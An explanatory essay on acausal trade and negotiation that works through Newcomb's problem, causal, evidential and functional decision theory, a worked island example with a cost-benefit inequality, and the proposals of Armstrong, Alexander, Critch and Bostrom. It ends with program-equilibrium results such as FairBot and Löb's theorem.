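# Acausal negotiation: when to deal with counterparties you cannot observe or affect, and when to ignore them

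## What it means to negotiate with someone you cannot reach

Acausal negotiation means deciding what to do by reasoning about how an agent you cannot causally reach would respond to your choice. Neither of you can message, observe, pay or punish the other. The subject belongs to decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose, and to game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what other agents choose. Most writers use the term "acausal trade". *Acausal Trade*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, defines it as two agents each benefiting "by predicting what the other wants and doing it". LessWrong is an internet forum that has hosted much of this discussion. "Negotiation" is a broader term because the other agent might make a threat instead of an offer.

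Suppose you live on an island that no boat or radio signal can leave. You care about giant tortoises, wherever they live. Your island has none, but it has a stand of old fruit trees. From what you know of the region, you think there may be a second island, just as isolated, with tortoises and one inhabitant, who cares about old fruit trees. You could spend an afternoon a week pruning the trees, and the other islander could spend one keeping rats off the tortoise eggs. Each of you would benefit a good deal from the other's chore but not at all from your own, and neither of you will ever find out whether the other did it. Should you prune the trees?

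You and the other islander have no contract, no reputation to protect and no second round, so an ordinary trader would leave the trees alone. The argument for pruning is that the other islander faces the same problem and may well think about it the way you do. If so, your decision to prune is evidence that the other islander will guard the eggs, and a decision to skip the chore is evidence that the rats will get them. The dispute is over whether this connection gives you a reason to act, even though your choice doesn't cause the other islander's.

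The other islander is the counterparty, meaning the agent on the other side, whom you know only by inference. You engage with the counterparty when you let a belief about what it would do in return change what you do, and you ignore it when you act as you would have if you had never considered it.

People care about strangers in distant countries and even about the long dead, as LessWrong points out, so it isn't so strange to care about tortoises you will never see. You can't count on the other islander to do the work while you skip yours, because a counterparty good enough at prediction to be worth dealing with would predict that you'd skip it.

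LessWrong gives an example with two programs. Time is the most valuable resource for the first program's goal, and space is the most valuable for the second's. Neither author knows which sort of universe their program will run in. In a universe with plenty of space, the first program can do little for its own goal but a lot for the other's. An author who judged the program by its results across all possible universes would therefore have it help with the other program's goal whenever it ran in a universe better suited to that goal, provided the other author would reach the same conclusion.

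Whether you will ever interact with the counterparty matters more than how far away they are. In *"Fully" acausal trade*, Armstrong (2019) compares a copy of yourself in the next room with a copy in another universe. You will interact with the first after you have both chosen, but never with the second. Armstrong reserves the phrase "fully" acausal trade for cases like the second, which include the islanders.

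### Newcomb's problem and the copy

The islanders' problem builds on two older puzzles. *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (Nozick, 1969) introduced philosophers to one of them, which the physicist William Newcomb had devised. You face a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time has already filled the opaque box or left it empty, and has gone home. She put the million there only if she predicted that you would take the opaque box alone. Do you take only the opaque box, or both?

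In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Carlsmith's *Can you control the past* (2021) describes a version in which you play against a perfect copy of yourself. You are a deterministic AI system that wants money only for itself. The authorities copy you, move the copy far away and give you both identical inputs. Each of you can either send the other a million dollars or take a thousand. Each of you also has a whiteboard, and Carlsmith observes that if you want certain words to appear on the copy's board, you only have to write them on your own.

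Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that the two puzzles are the same. In both, you can take a sure $1,000, and you may also receive $1 million, but nothing you do now affects whether you get the million. You get it only if some process that could serve to predict your choice turns out the right way. That process might be a detailed simulation, or it might be another person in your position making her own choice, even if she resembles you only roughly.

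### How three decision theories judge them

Under causal decision theory, you pick the action with the best effects. The opaque box is already full or empty, so you take both boxes. You also take the thousand in the copy case, because you can't influence the copy's choice. Lewis held that this is the right choice no matter how alike the two players are.

Under evidential decision theory, you pick the action you would be happiest to learn you had taken. You take one box, because leaving the thousand is strong evidence that the million is there. You also cooperate, because sending the money is strong evidence that the copy is sending it too.

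*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposes that you treat your decision as the output of a fixed procedure and ask which output would turn out best, given that everything running the procedure will produce the same one. The paper compares this to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which give the same answer to the same sum if both work, even though neither affects the other. The predictor has a model of your procedure and your copy runs it, so you again take one box and cooperate.

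Functional decision theory is also updateless, which means you choose the policy that looks best from before your observations and keep to it afterwards. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) illustrates the difference with a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts in the million only if she predicts that you will leave the thousand even after seeing it. Once you can see the money, leaving the thousand is no longer evidence about whether the million is there, so the evidential reasoner takes both boxes, as the causal one does. The updateless agent still takes only one, because agents with that policy are the ones who find the million there.

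*Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw* (Leslie, 1991) imagines a universe with a mirror-image half, where your double throws a stone whenever you throw one. Leslie granted that you don't throw the second stone, but said you can ensure that it flies, and he called this link between you and your copy "quasi-causing". He thought it as good a reason to act as real causing, even when the replica is imperfect. Lewis's position rules this out, because you will get your million or not regardless of what you do, so you may as well have the thousand.

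Philosophers still disagree about whether to take one box or two in Newcomb's problem. In the 2009 PhilPapers survey, which Carlsmith cites, 31% of respondents favoured two boxes, 21% favoured one, and 47% gave some other answer. By 2020, 39% favoured two boxes and 31% favoured one. Defenders of two boxes often say that Newcomb's predictor just rewards irrational people. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that she rewards a choice, however you arrive at it, and that anyone is free to make it. This reply is fair, but their own theory is incomplete, because it needs an account of what would follow if a fixed procedure gave an output that it does not give. Soares and Fallenstein conceded in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2014) that no fully satisfactory account existed, and Demski and Garrabrant still listed it as an open problem in *Embedded Agency* (2019).

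### A short history

Most of the ideas behind acausal trade are older than the term. Douglas Hofstadter coined "superrationality" for players who cooperate because each expects the others to reason the same way, and David Gauthier argued in 1994 for choosing by general policy. In the late 2000s the discussion moved to mailing lists and forums. Rolf Nelson suggested in 2007 that people might deter a hostile AI by promising to simulate it, and Wei Dai set out updateless decision theory in 2009. Roko's basilisk, a notorious post about a future AI that punishes those who did not help to build it, followed in 2010. EA Forum's *Acausal trade* dates the LessWrong wiki entry to March 2012. In 2017 Stuart Armstrong wrote a series of posts on how such trades might work, and Caspar Oesterheld developed evidential cooperation, in which agents across a very large universe cooperate because their choices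 correlate. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, presented what he describes as the first formal game-theoretic model of that idea. LessWrong's list of posts also includes two from 2019 on the dangers, one by Daniel Kokotajlo on races to commit first and one by Armstrong on AI systems that reject all deals. The debate continues in *Who's afraid of acausal trades*, a LessWrong post of March 2026 that defends such trades as ordinary bets on unusually indirect information, and in *If we're in a sim, it's being used for acausal trade*, which argues that a simulated world like ours would hold information that acausal traders want.

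### An inequality for deciding

Whether you should prune the trees comes down to five quantities:

- *q* is the chance that a counterparty exists and wants the thing you could do.
- *D*, the dependence, is the chance that the counterparty does its part if you do yours, minus the chance that it does so if you do not.
- *b* is your benefit if the counterparty does its part.
- *c* is the cost to you of doing your own part.
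- *k* is the cost and risk of thinking about the matter at all.

Engage if

*q* × *D* × *b* > *c* + *k*

and otherwise ignore. This is bookkeeping for the reader, a way to keep the considerations apart, and not a theorem from the literature.

*D* is a difference because you might get the benefit without doing anything. *Who's afraid of acausal trades* gives the example of a vanished civilisation that cared a great deal about apples in particular places. You have some evidence that its descendants would give fifty dollars to your favourite charity if you put an apple in the right spot. One commenter objected that if the descendants never check for the apple, and donate because they expect you to have placed it, the charity gets the money whether or not you place it. The objection is partly right. You have a reason to place the apple only if their expectation depends in some way on what you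 actually do, and *D* measures how much it depends on that.

Suppose you put the chance of a second islander who cares about fruit trees at one in ten, so *q* = 0.1. You think this person is 20 percentage points more likely to guard the eggs if you prune than if you don't, so *D* = 0.2. Safe eggs are worth 100 to you, and pruning takes effort worth 1. The left side is 0.1 × 0.2 × 100 = 2, so engaging is better than ignoring if *k* is below 1. If *D* is only 0.05, the left side falls to 0.5, and ignoring is better even if thinking takes no effort.

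Newcomb's problem fits the same form, with *q* = 1 and *k* = 0. Let *R* be the predictor's reliability, averaged over the case where you take the thousand and the case where you leave it. Then *D* is 2*R* − 1, and leaving the thousand pays when (2*R* − 1) × 1,000,000 exceeds 1,000, that is, when *R* exceeds 0.5005. Lewis found the same threshold in 1979 and remarked that it "is not a very high standard of reliability". The islanders need somewhat higher reliability. With *q* = 0.1 and thinking free, *D* must exceed 0.1, which corresponds to a predictor who is right 55% of the time.

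The decision theories disagree about *D*. Soares and Fallenstein show how a causal reasoner plays against a copy of herself in a game that gives each player 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. She assumes the copy cooperates with some fixed probability *p*, so she expects 2*p* from cooperating and 2*p* + 1 from defecting, and she defects. Because she uses the same *p* in both sums, she has set *D* to zero, and no benefit is large enough to make her engage. The exception is when the counterparty predicts her by running a copy so detailed that she cannot tell whether she is the copy. Her choice may then cause the counterparty's response, so *D* is above zero on causal grounds alone.

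Evidential and functional reasoners both allow a positive *D* without any such simulation, but they count different things towards it. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a lesion that makes people enjoy smoking and also gives them cancer, though smoking itself is harmless. On the standard account, an evidential reasoner refuses to smoke because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. A functional reasoner smokes because the lesion contains no model of her and doesn't depend on what she decides. A bare correlation with a distant agent therefore raises *D* for the evidential reasoner but leaves it at zero for the functional one.

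The inequality also gives bad results when *b* is enormous, because a large enough promised benefit outweighs *q* and *D* however small they are. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, and *Who's afraid of acausal trades* leaves it unsolved.

### Three ways of ignoring

You can ignore a counterparty by not acting on its supposed wishes. For example, you think about the other islander, decide that *q* × *D* × *b* is too small, and leave the trees alone. By then you have already spent *k*, so it no longer counts against engaging, and you compare only *q* × *D* × *b* with *c*. If the decision looked close when you started thinking, you may find it harder to stop at this point than you expected.

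You can also commit in advance not to respond, whatever you conclude later. This differs from not acting, because a counterparty that can predict you can also predict the commitment. Soares and Fallenstein describe a blackmailer who could release a virus that would cost both him and his victim at least $150 million unless the victim pays him $100 million. He releases it only if he is confident of payment. Once the virus is out, paying costs the victim less than refusing, but he never releases it against a victim whose settled policy is to refuse. If you refuse every counterparty, however, you also lose good offers.

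Or you can choose not to work out what the counterparty wants or would do at all, which keeps *k* close to zero. A commenter on *Who's afraid of acausal trades* recommends something like this, arguing that the agents in question make up so tiny a share of all possible ones that they don't deserve even "one atom-nanosecond" of computing. But choosing this deliberately requires at least a rough guess that *q* × *D* × *b* is small or that *k* is large, and making that guess takes a little of the thinking you wanted to avoid.

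## Estimating who might be out there and what they want

Before you can decide about the fruit trees, you need a value for *q*. You have to estimate it from a general model of the region that covers how many islands there probably are, how often people settle on them, and what those people tend to like. That model is your only source of beliefs about the other islander, who relies on a similar one for beliefs about you.

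It helps to estimate *q* by multiplying the chance that a counterparty exists by the chance that it wants your act if it exists. The 0.1 in the running example might come from a 50% chance that someone lives on the second island and a 20% chance that such a person would care about old fruit trees.

The wiki entry on LessWrong describes two ways to infer that a counterparty exists. People can expect there to be others with similar goals, needs and ways of thinking, because humans tend to be alike. A superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any person, could expect others like it to exist, because greater intelligence helps with almost any goal and agents everywhere will therefore tend to pursue it. The first inference also gives some evidence of what the counterparty wants, but the second gives very little, because agents with almost any goal would tend to pursue intelligence.

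### Unusual agents and shrinking networks

In his 2017 series on LessWrong, Armstrong stresses how little each side can know about the other. A distant agent may have a statistical estimate of how often life evolves and may have run some simulations, but it knows nothing about you in particular, and you can't tell it if you are unusual. Suppose you love tortoises so much that you would prune trees all week to protect them. The other islander would gain a lot from dealing with you, but will plan for a typical islander, who might prune for only an afternoon.

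Your own existence gives you some private evidence. Armstrong imagines a type of agent that is either vanishingly rare or fairly common. If you belong to that type, you should think it more likely that the type is common, because you exist. Only agents of your type can reason this way, because nobody else has observed one, so your type will trade mostly with itself.

Unusual agents gain less from acausal trade, but they also have less reason to take part. In Armstrong's example, humans all want the same thing and appoint one person to decide everything for them. By coincidence, they choose someone whose way of making decisions has no connection with anyone else's. Distant agents predict humanity from the typical human, so her decisions don't change how they treat humanity. Her *D* in the inequality is therefore zero, and she can abandon humanity's side of every deal without losing anything.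 Humanity can't plan to exploit this, because a distant agent could predict a deliberate appointment.

Armstrong also points out that when a network of acausal traders loses members, the remaining members gain less from trading and so contribute less. He calls this the "double decrease". Suppose each islander in a large archipelago works in proportion to the number of other islanders who might repay the work. If half of them drop out, each of the rest does half as much, and the total falls to a quarter. Growth has the opposite effect, because it adds members and leads each one to contribute more.

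An acausal trade network might be small because its possible members have incompatible goals or different ideas of a fair split, or because their designers built them not to trade. Armstrong thinks there may be no acausal trade at all if every agent is unusual enough, but he also allows that there may be so many possible agents that a lot of trade happens anyway. Nobody has the data to choose between these two possibilities.

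### Counterparties that want the opposite

For each agent that wants you to do something in an acausal negotiation, there may be another that wants you not to. This is also the usual objection to Pascal's wager, the argument that you should believe in God because an infinite reward outweighs any finite loss. There are many possible gods, and some of them might reward you for believing in a rival or for believing in nothing. Unless you can say which gods are more likely, the rewards give you no reason to choose one belief over another.

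Suppose the person on the second island might instead be fond of a beetle that lives in dead fruit wood. This person hopes you will leave your trees to rot, and is 20 percentage points more likely to guard the tortoise eggs if you do. You think 18% of possible islanders are like this, so the chance that one of them lives on the second island is 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.09. Pruning still gains you 0.10 × 0.2 × 100 = 2 from the chance of a fruit tree lover, but it now loses you 0.09 × 0.2 × 100 = 1.8 from the chance of a beetle lover. The net *q* is 0.01, and the left side of the inequality has fallen from 2 to 0.2. Pruning takes effort worth 1, so you should ignore the second island even if thinking about it takes no effort.

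Rival counterparties cancel out only if you have reason to think the two kinds of islander are about equally common, and you may have reason to think otherwise. If you put the chance of a beetle lover at 0.02, the net *q* is 0.08 and the left side is 1.6, so pruning is worthwhile if *k* is below 0.6. The objection is strongest when the demand is arbitrary and you can't say why more agents would want it than want its opposite. It is also strong when you heard about the counterparty from someone else, who may have picked it from a great many and left out its rivals.

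The problem remains when the benefit is larger. If safe eggs were worth 1,000 to you, a net *q* of 0.01 would give 0.01 × 0.2 × 1,000 = 2, and you should prune. But if you then raised your estimate for beetle lovers from 0.09 to 0.11, the result would be −2, and you should leave the trees to rot. A larger benefit makes it more important to know which kind of islander is more common, but it doesn't help you find out.

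### Dealing with everyone at once

The main reply to this objection is to consider the whole population of possible counterparties, rather than guess at one, and look for an act that many of them would want and few would oppose. Tastes in fruit trees nearly cancel out, but most islanders who care about other islands at all would presumably prefer that you not burn your forest down. Suppose there is a 0.30 chance that someone on the second island wants you to keep your campfires away from the trees, and a 0.01 chance that someone there wants a fire. With the other numbers unchanged, the left side is (0.30 − 0.01) × 0.2 × 100 = 5.8.

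Scott Alexander gave the most ambitious version of this reply in *The Hour I First Believed* (2018). The essay combines acausal trade with four other ideas to argue that all the superintelligences in existence would merge into a single being whose wishes are the moral law. He published it on April Fools' Day, partly so that he could say he was only joking.

One hypothesis is that every logically coherent mathematical structure exists as a universe, and that simpler universes exist "more" in some sense. This is called the mathematical multiverse and is associated with the physicist Max Tegmark. If it is real, a superintelligence could work out what other universes contain without observing them, starting with the simplest.

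Another is the "values handshake". Suppose one AI wants to fill the universe with paperclips and another wants to fill it with thumbtacks, and both know that the first has a 60% chance of winning a war between them. They can avoid the war if each rewrites itself to value paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix. This can be better than splitting the territory, because they can then use each resource for whichever product it suits.

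Alexander then borrows a puzzle called counterfactual mugging. A perfect predictor tosses a coin. On heads, he asks you for $5. On tails, he gives you $1,000,000, but only if he predicts you would have paid on heads. Suppose the coin lands heads. Paying now gains you nothing, but before the toss a policy of paying was worth about $500,000 on average. An updateless agent pays because it follows the policy that was best before the toss. Alexander thinks a powerful AI might similarly look after weak ones because it could have been weak itself.

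An AI may also be able to run detailed copies of a person, which would give it a way to reward people in universes it can't reach.

According to the argument, civilisations in many universes build superintelligences, which take control. Each superintelligence estimates what the others want. Striking a separate deal with each would be inefficient, so they all join one pact, in which every member replaces its own values with the average of everyone's. If stronger members give weaker ones full weight, the pact maximises its members' total welfare, which is what utilitarians think morality requires. People can't join fully, but they can earn a kind of provisional membership by behaving well.

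If this worked, rival counterparties would no longer be a problem, because the average would include their opposing wishes. You would only need to know what the average is, and Alexander's answer is that you should be a good person. His claim that joining the pact is always in a superintelligence's interest is weak, because one that could stay out and still receive what the others contribute would do better to stay out. Alexander's argument requires each member's decision to join to depend on whether the others join, so it assumes a high *D*.

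### Whether the pact needs perfect simulations

In *Universes Out of Sync*, an article in an undergraduate philosophy journal, Heinen (2022) argues that Alexander's superintelligences could not trade at all. Heinen says a perfect simulation of a universe would itself be a real universe, because it would be qualitatively identical to one. Since Alexander assumes that real universes can't communicate, Heinen concludes that the AI running the simulation couldn't observe it, which it would need to do to trade.

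This argument confuses a distant universe with the AI's copy of it. Even a perfect copy runs on the AI's own computers, and the AI can read their memory. Alexander's assumption only prevents the AI from receiving information from the original, which it doesn't need.

Heinen's argument against imperfect simulations is stronger. A small initial error would grow until the simulation no longer matched the original, and the AI would never notice, because it has no original to check against. A simple AI would also fall behind when simulating a more complex one. To prevent this, the members would have to agree to limit their own complexity, but they couldn't agree on anything until they could already trade.

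That is a serious problem for the pact as Alexander describes it, in which each member knows exactly what the others will do. It is less of a problem for acausal trade in general, which only needs *D* to be high enough to make the trade worth what you give up. You might be able to predict whether someone in the other islander's position would keep a bargain even if you can't predict details such as what they will have for breakfast.

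Heinen's last objection is that the mathematical multiverse treats everything as mathematics, including consciousness, and nobody understands consciousness well enough to be sure of that. This is fair, but Alexander could drop the mathematical multiverse, because an ordinary physical universe would also contain a great many distant agents if it is large enough.

### Norms that many civilisations might share

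Andrew Critch, who has proved theorems about when this kind of cooperation is feasible, also rejects one-on-one deals. In *Acausal normalcy*, Critch (2023) suggests working out what the "acausal economy" as a whole would value and producing that, so that many civilisations reward you. He argues that agreements about norms matter more than trades. Civilisations could reach such agreements by reasoning about each other, which he thinks takes less computation than simulation. Each would have some say in the result and could refuse certain kinds of trade, much as countries impose embargoes. He regards moral philosophy as humanity's rough attempt to work out these norms.

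Critch's argument works only if many civilisations think about what all of them could accept, and reach similar answers without communicating. His main candidate for a shared answer is respect for boundaries, which means getting consent from whoever is on the other side before you cross. By a boundary he means anything that roughly separates one region from another causally, such as a cell membrane, a person's skin, a garden fence, a firewall or a national border. He contrasts "You should get my consent before entering my home" with a rule that you should copy each season's fashions. The rule about homes seems more important to most people, and Critch thinks this is because it concerns a boundary. On a cosmic scale, the same norm would require aliens to get our consent before they visit Earth.

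To explain how civilisations that never communicate could settle on the same norm, Critch (2026), in *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal*, starts from a puzzle in the style of the economist Thomas Schelling. You have agreed to meet someone in Paris during the day tomorrow, but you haven't set a place or time, and every phone in the city is now dead. If you both know this, you will probably both go to the Eiffel Tower at noon. Now add ten people chosen at random, all trying to end up where the largest group does. Critch expects you to become more confident that the Eiffel Tower is the right choice, because it is easier to predict the most common choice in a large group than the choice of one person. Some people would stay at home if they thought the trip was likely to fail. As confidence rises, more of them set out, which gives everyone else more reason to go.

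Critch then replaces the meeting place with a moral question. He imagines asking the members of every plausible kind of intelligent civilisation, each separately, whether some behaviour is good or bad. They are all trying to give the most common answer, and this is common knowledge among them. A behaviour is "Schelling-good" if the most common answer is "good", which Critch says isn't the same as being good. He expects agreement on simple questions, such as whether lying counts against a plan, because norms that help civilisations survive and grow tend to be held by larger populations.

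The Paris example is of limited help with distant civilisations. A bigger crowd makes you surer of the most common answer only if you know roughly what sort of crowd it is. You know a good deal about people who might be in Paris, but you have seen only one civilisation. The answer also depends on how you put the question. A commenter on *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* considers a civilisation that is happy to steal from outsiders, who would include you. Its members might agree that "stealing is bad" is the answer most would give, but they would find the question odd, because they think of stealing from each other and from outsiders as different things. If asked about each separately, they might expect everyone to say that stealing from outsiders is good.

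What an agent would say in Critch's game can also differ from what it would do for you. The game stipulates that everyone is trying to agree, and nobody has to give anything up. An agent could call honesty good but do nothing to reward yours. A Schelling answer is therefore some evidence about what counterparties approve of, but *q* is about whether they want it enough to do something in return.

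### The cosmic host

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a similar case in his draft paper *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024), but he assumes less about how the agreement comes about. His "cosmic host" is the entity or group whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale. It could consist of galactic civilisations, superintelligences, simulators or gods.

Bostrom thinks a host probably exists, because it could exist in several independent ways. If the universe is infinite and much the same everywhere, as some astronomical evidence suggests, it contains infinitely many advanced civilisations. Some theories in physics imply a vast number of other universes. We might be living in a simulation, in which case there is at least one simulator. We might also build a superintelligence that later becomes part of the host.

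The host may care about places it doesn't control, and it could influence them indirectly. Suppose you care about something in the host's territory. The host can base its treatment of that thing on its prediction of what you do in your own territory. If you take this into account, the host has influenced you without any causal contact. The host's members could coordinate with each other in the same way, or they might come to share values because advanced civilisations develop along similar lines.

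If the host has norms, Bostrom thinks we have prudential and moral reasons to respect them. He compares us to a passenger in a sleeping compartment whose companions have all asked to keep the window open. Even a passenger strong enough to shut it may have a moral reason to leave it open. He adds that if there are objective moral truths, the host is likely to know more of them than we do.

Bostrom's argument mainly concerns the first part of *q*, the chance that some powerful counterparty exists. If he is right, that chance is close to one. He is much more tentative about whether the counterparty wants any particular thing from you. He allows that the members of the host might be in conflict or have nothing to do with each other, and says we don't know how they would weigh different interests. They might give each civilisation one vote, or give more votes to older or more powerful ones.

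### How much you can infer about what they want

The choice of weighting can change the answer even if you know what every member wants. Wei Dai, in a comment on *Acausal normalcy*, asked why civilisations would settle on norms at all, instead of merging all their goals into one as in Alexander's pact. Critch replied that merging leaves each party open to exploitation, so they would first need rules about how to merge and with whom. For example, they could add up everyone's welfare or multiply it. Suppose one option gives two members 10 and 0, and another gives them 4 each. Adding favours the first option, by 10 to 8, and multiplying favours the second, by 16 to 0. A member could also exaggerate its preferences to get a larger share. Critch's reply is a good one, and it also applies to Alexander's pact, because there is no single "average" of everyone's values to work out and follow.

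Dai also worried that most of the acausal economy might consist of AI systems whose goals their makers never intended. He thinks human civilisation is at high risk from AI and sees no reason to consider it unusual. Another commenter expected this economy to favour agents that expand aggressively, since those that grab the most resources have the most to trade with. Both populations would be hard to predict from human moral philosophy.

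Norms may also rest on facts about the cosmos that we don't know. A LessWrong review of *Acausal normalcy* gives the hypothetical example of most civilisations hating logarithmic spirals. There would then be a norm against these spirals that nobody on Earth knew about. Critch's partial answer is that civilisations would probably all prefer norms that newcomers can discover in the time available. That might protect you from punishment for breaking a norm you couldn't have known about, but it doesn't help you find out what would earn a reward.

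The same review expresses doubt that respect for boundaries would be among the norms, and says that Critch has produced little compelling mathematics to support the idea. A commenter explained the example about homes and fashions more simply, saying that people care far more about keeping strangers out of their houses than about whether strangers dress well. If this explanation is sufficient, the norm is to give weight to what others want, and boundaries matter only because people tend to care about them a lot.

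Even a widely shared norm might not protect or reward you. According to the review, the usual reason to be nice to others is to get them to be nice to you, and this reason is weaker for an agent with little to fear from anyone. Humans may not be advanced enough to count as members, or our treatment of animals may already have marked us as agents that others are allowed to mistreat. One reader of Critch's post asked why aliens would bother to get our consent when we have so little to offer them.

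Alexander argues that powerful agents look after weak ones because they might have been weak themselves, but this argument only moves updateless agents. It gives no reason to help to an agent that already knows it is powerful and decides on that basis. Bostrom points out that a primitive civilisation may later build a superintelligence worth dealing with. This gives the host some reason to care what we do now, though less if it expects us to fail or to build something hostile.

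The acts with the highest *q* are therefore the ones that almost any agent would want, such as keeping promises and not attacking people. But you probably do those things already, so doing them doesn't count as engaging. For example, you had reason not to burn your forest down even without considering the second island. Critch says that acausal considerations mostly push people a little further towards ordinary values like honesty, nonviolence and charity.

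Bostrom discusses a case where the host's wishes might change what people do. He suggests the host may want us to build superintelligence, because a superintelligence could work out the cosmic norms and have the power to act on them. If so, the host would oppose delays that greatly raise the chance that we never build one. But he also says the host would not want a quarrelsome superintelligence, and that it is very unclear whether building one sooner would make it more or less agreeable to the host. Someone deciding whether to support a delay would have to weigh hosts that want speed against hosts that want care, with no good way to tell which are more common.

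## Checking whether the other side's choice depends on yours

Suppose you are sure that the other islander exists and loves fruit trees. They will never see your trees and can only guess whether you prune them, and nothing you do this afternoon will change that guess. You could sit in the shade instead of pruning and hope that someone is guarding the eggs anyway. Whether you should free-ride like this depends on *D*.

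The LessWrong post behind the apple example plays down the difficulty of acausal trades by comparing them with ordinary ones. In an ordinary trade, the two sides usually meet and learn what each other wants, and each later checks that the other delivered. Many trades lack one of these steps. You can buy eggs from an unattended stall without meeting the farmer, or pay a charity to plant a tree abroad without checking that it did. On this view, an acausal trade is riskier because it lacks both steps, but it isn't a different kind of thing.

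The commenter who objected to the apple example thought this comparison hid a causal link. Readers naturally assume that the vanished civilisation's descendants will look for the apple and pay because they find it. The egg farmer can also count the money in the box, but the two islands have no causal link in either direction. The commenter is right that this matters. You are less sure what the other side wants if you have never met, which lowers *q*. If neither side can check what the other does, you lose the usual reason for the other side's behaviour to depend on yours, and *D* is zero unless you can find another reason.

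A deal also needs the dependence to run both ways, with each person doing their chore only because of what they expect from the other. The other islander faces the same inequality as you, with a *D* that measures how far your pruning depends on whether they guard the eggs. If you enjoy pruning and would do it regardless, their *D* is zero, and an islander who understands you well won't guard the eggs.

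### From accuracy to dependence

Suppose the other islander guards the eggs if they predict that you will prune, and otherwise doesn't bother. They predict correctly with probability *a*, whatever you do. If you prune, they guard the eggs with probability *a*. If you don't, they guard the eggs only by mistake, with probability 1 − *a*. So, as with Newcomb's predictor,

*D* = *a* − (1 − *a*) = 2*a* − 1

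*D* is 0 for a counterparty that guesses by tossing a coin, 0.2 (the figure in the running example) for one with 60% accuracy, and 1 for a perfect predictor.

A counterparty can have a good track record even if its prediction doesn't depend on your choice. Suppose nine out of ten islanders in your position prune their trees, and the counterparty predicts pruning for everybody. It is right 90% of the time, which seems to give a *D* of 0.8. But it would predict that you prune even if you didn't, so *D* is zero. The formula that gives 0.8 works only if the counterparty is equally accurate whether or not you prune. Otherwise, *D* is its accuracy when you prune plus its accuracy when you don't, minus 1, which here is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. Armstrong's distant agents, who know only what a typical human does, are predictors of roughly this kind.

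Many possible counterparties won't be making their choice conditional on yours at all. Some would guard the eggs out of kindness, and others would never get up early enough. If *s* is the share who do their part only when they predict that you will do yours, then

*D* = *s* × (2*a* − 1)

If a quarter of possible islanders are conditional and they are right 60% of the time, *D* is 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05, which is too low to make pruning worthwhile. They would have to be right 90% of the time to bring *D* back to 0.2. Kind people guard the eggs whatever you do, so a region full of them is good for the tortoises but gives you less reason to prune.

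### Simulating each other

The other islander's choice can depend on yours if each of you simulates the other to work out what they will do. The clearest results come from games between computer programs. Filan (2026), in *49*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, discusses them with Caspar Oesterheld, who proved several of them. In one game, two players each choose between taking $1 for themselves and giving the other $3. This is a prisoner's dilemma, except that each player submits a program to choose for them, and each program can read the other's code first. In the inequality, *b* is 3 and *c* is 1, so giving pays if *D* is more than a third.

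Researchers have come up with the simplest cooperative program several times since the 1980s. It gives if the other program is identical to it, and otherwise takes. If your opponent submits this program, your best response is to submit it too, because that gets you $3 and any other program gets you at most $1. But one extra space in the code is enough to make two programs different, so two people who wrote their programs separately would probably fail to cooperate even if they had the same idea. Looking for other surface features isn't much better. Oesterheld recalls an early tournament in which many programs searched their opponents' code for particular words. He thinks the winner contained such words and defected anyway.

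It would be safer to look at what the other program does. Your program could run the other one and copy its choice. This works if only one side does it. If both do, the first program runs the second, which runs the first, and so on, so neither ever reaches a decision. Two civilisations that tried to simulate each other in full would have the same problem, as would two islanders who each wait to work out the other's decision before making their own.

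In Oesterheld's solution, there is a small probability ε that the program gives without simulating the other program. Otherwise, it simulates the other program and copies the result. When two of these programs meet, each level of simulation has a chance ε of being the last, so the chain is certain to end. The program at the last level gives, the one above it copies that, and so on up to the top, where both players give.

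This program gives if yours does, but if yours takes, it gives only when it skips the simulation, which happens with probability ε. So *D* is 1 − ε, or 0.99 if ε is 0.01. Giving is worthwhile whenever *D* is above a third, so it would still be worthwhile with an ε of 0.6. A small ε protects the program better against opponents who only take, but makes it slower. The chain has about 1/ε levels on average, so an ε of 0.01 means roughly a hundred nested simulations. Filan thought this wasteful. Oesterheld agreed, but pointed out that a program could recognise the pattern in advance and skip straight to the answer.

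Another drawback is that the program gives to anything that gives. It would give to a rock with "cooperate" written on it, even though *D* against a rock is zero. Filan would prefer a program that checks whether the other side would have given anyway, and takes the dollar if so, which amounts to checking both halves of *D*. But each simulation would then have to test two cases, and each test would contain two more, so the number of simulations would grow exponentially.

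Oesterheld agreed that such a program would be desirable, but he wasn't sure how much it matters. If someone who knows this field submits a program that always gives, they may have picked it at random from a set in which the other programs give only to players who treat unconditional givers well. You would then have a reason to be nice to the unconditional giver. An actual rock has no such author, so you have to judge what you are dealing with before you can estimate *D*.

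### Proofs in place of simulations

A program can also try to prove what the other will do. In the simplest version, it searches for a proof of the statement "if this program gives, the other program gives". If it finds one, it gives. Otherwise, it takes. When the program faces a copy of itself, both halves of the statement mean the same thing, so the proof is trivial. Extra spaces in the code no longer matter, because the proof is about what the programs do.

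A program called FairBot searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate, and cooperates if it finds one. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though neither seems able to prove anything until the other has. This follows from a result in logic called Löb's theorem.

A consistent system of logic can't prove that everything it proves is true. Löb's theorem is that if such a system can prove "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true" for a particular *P*, then it can also prove *P*.

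Let *P* be "both FairBots give". If *P* were provable, each FairBot would find a proof that the other gives, so each would give, and *P* would be true. This follows from their code, so the proof system can prove that if *P* is provable, then *P* is true. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove *P*. The FairBots find this proof, and both give.

Löb's theorem places no limit on how long a proof can be, but a real program has to stop searching for one at some point. Critch (2016) proved a version of the theorem for programs that consider only proofs up to a certain length. These programs still cooperate if they search far enough, even if they have different limits or are written differently. This is a big advantage over programs that test whether their opponent is identical.

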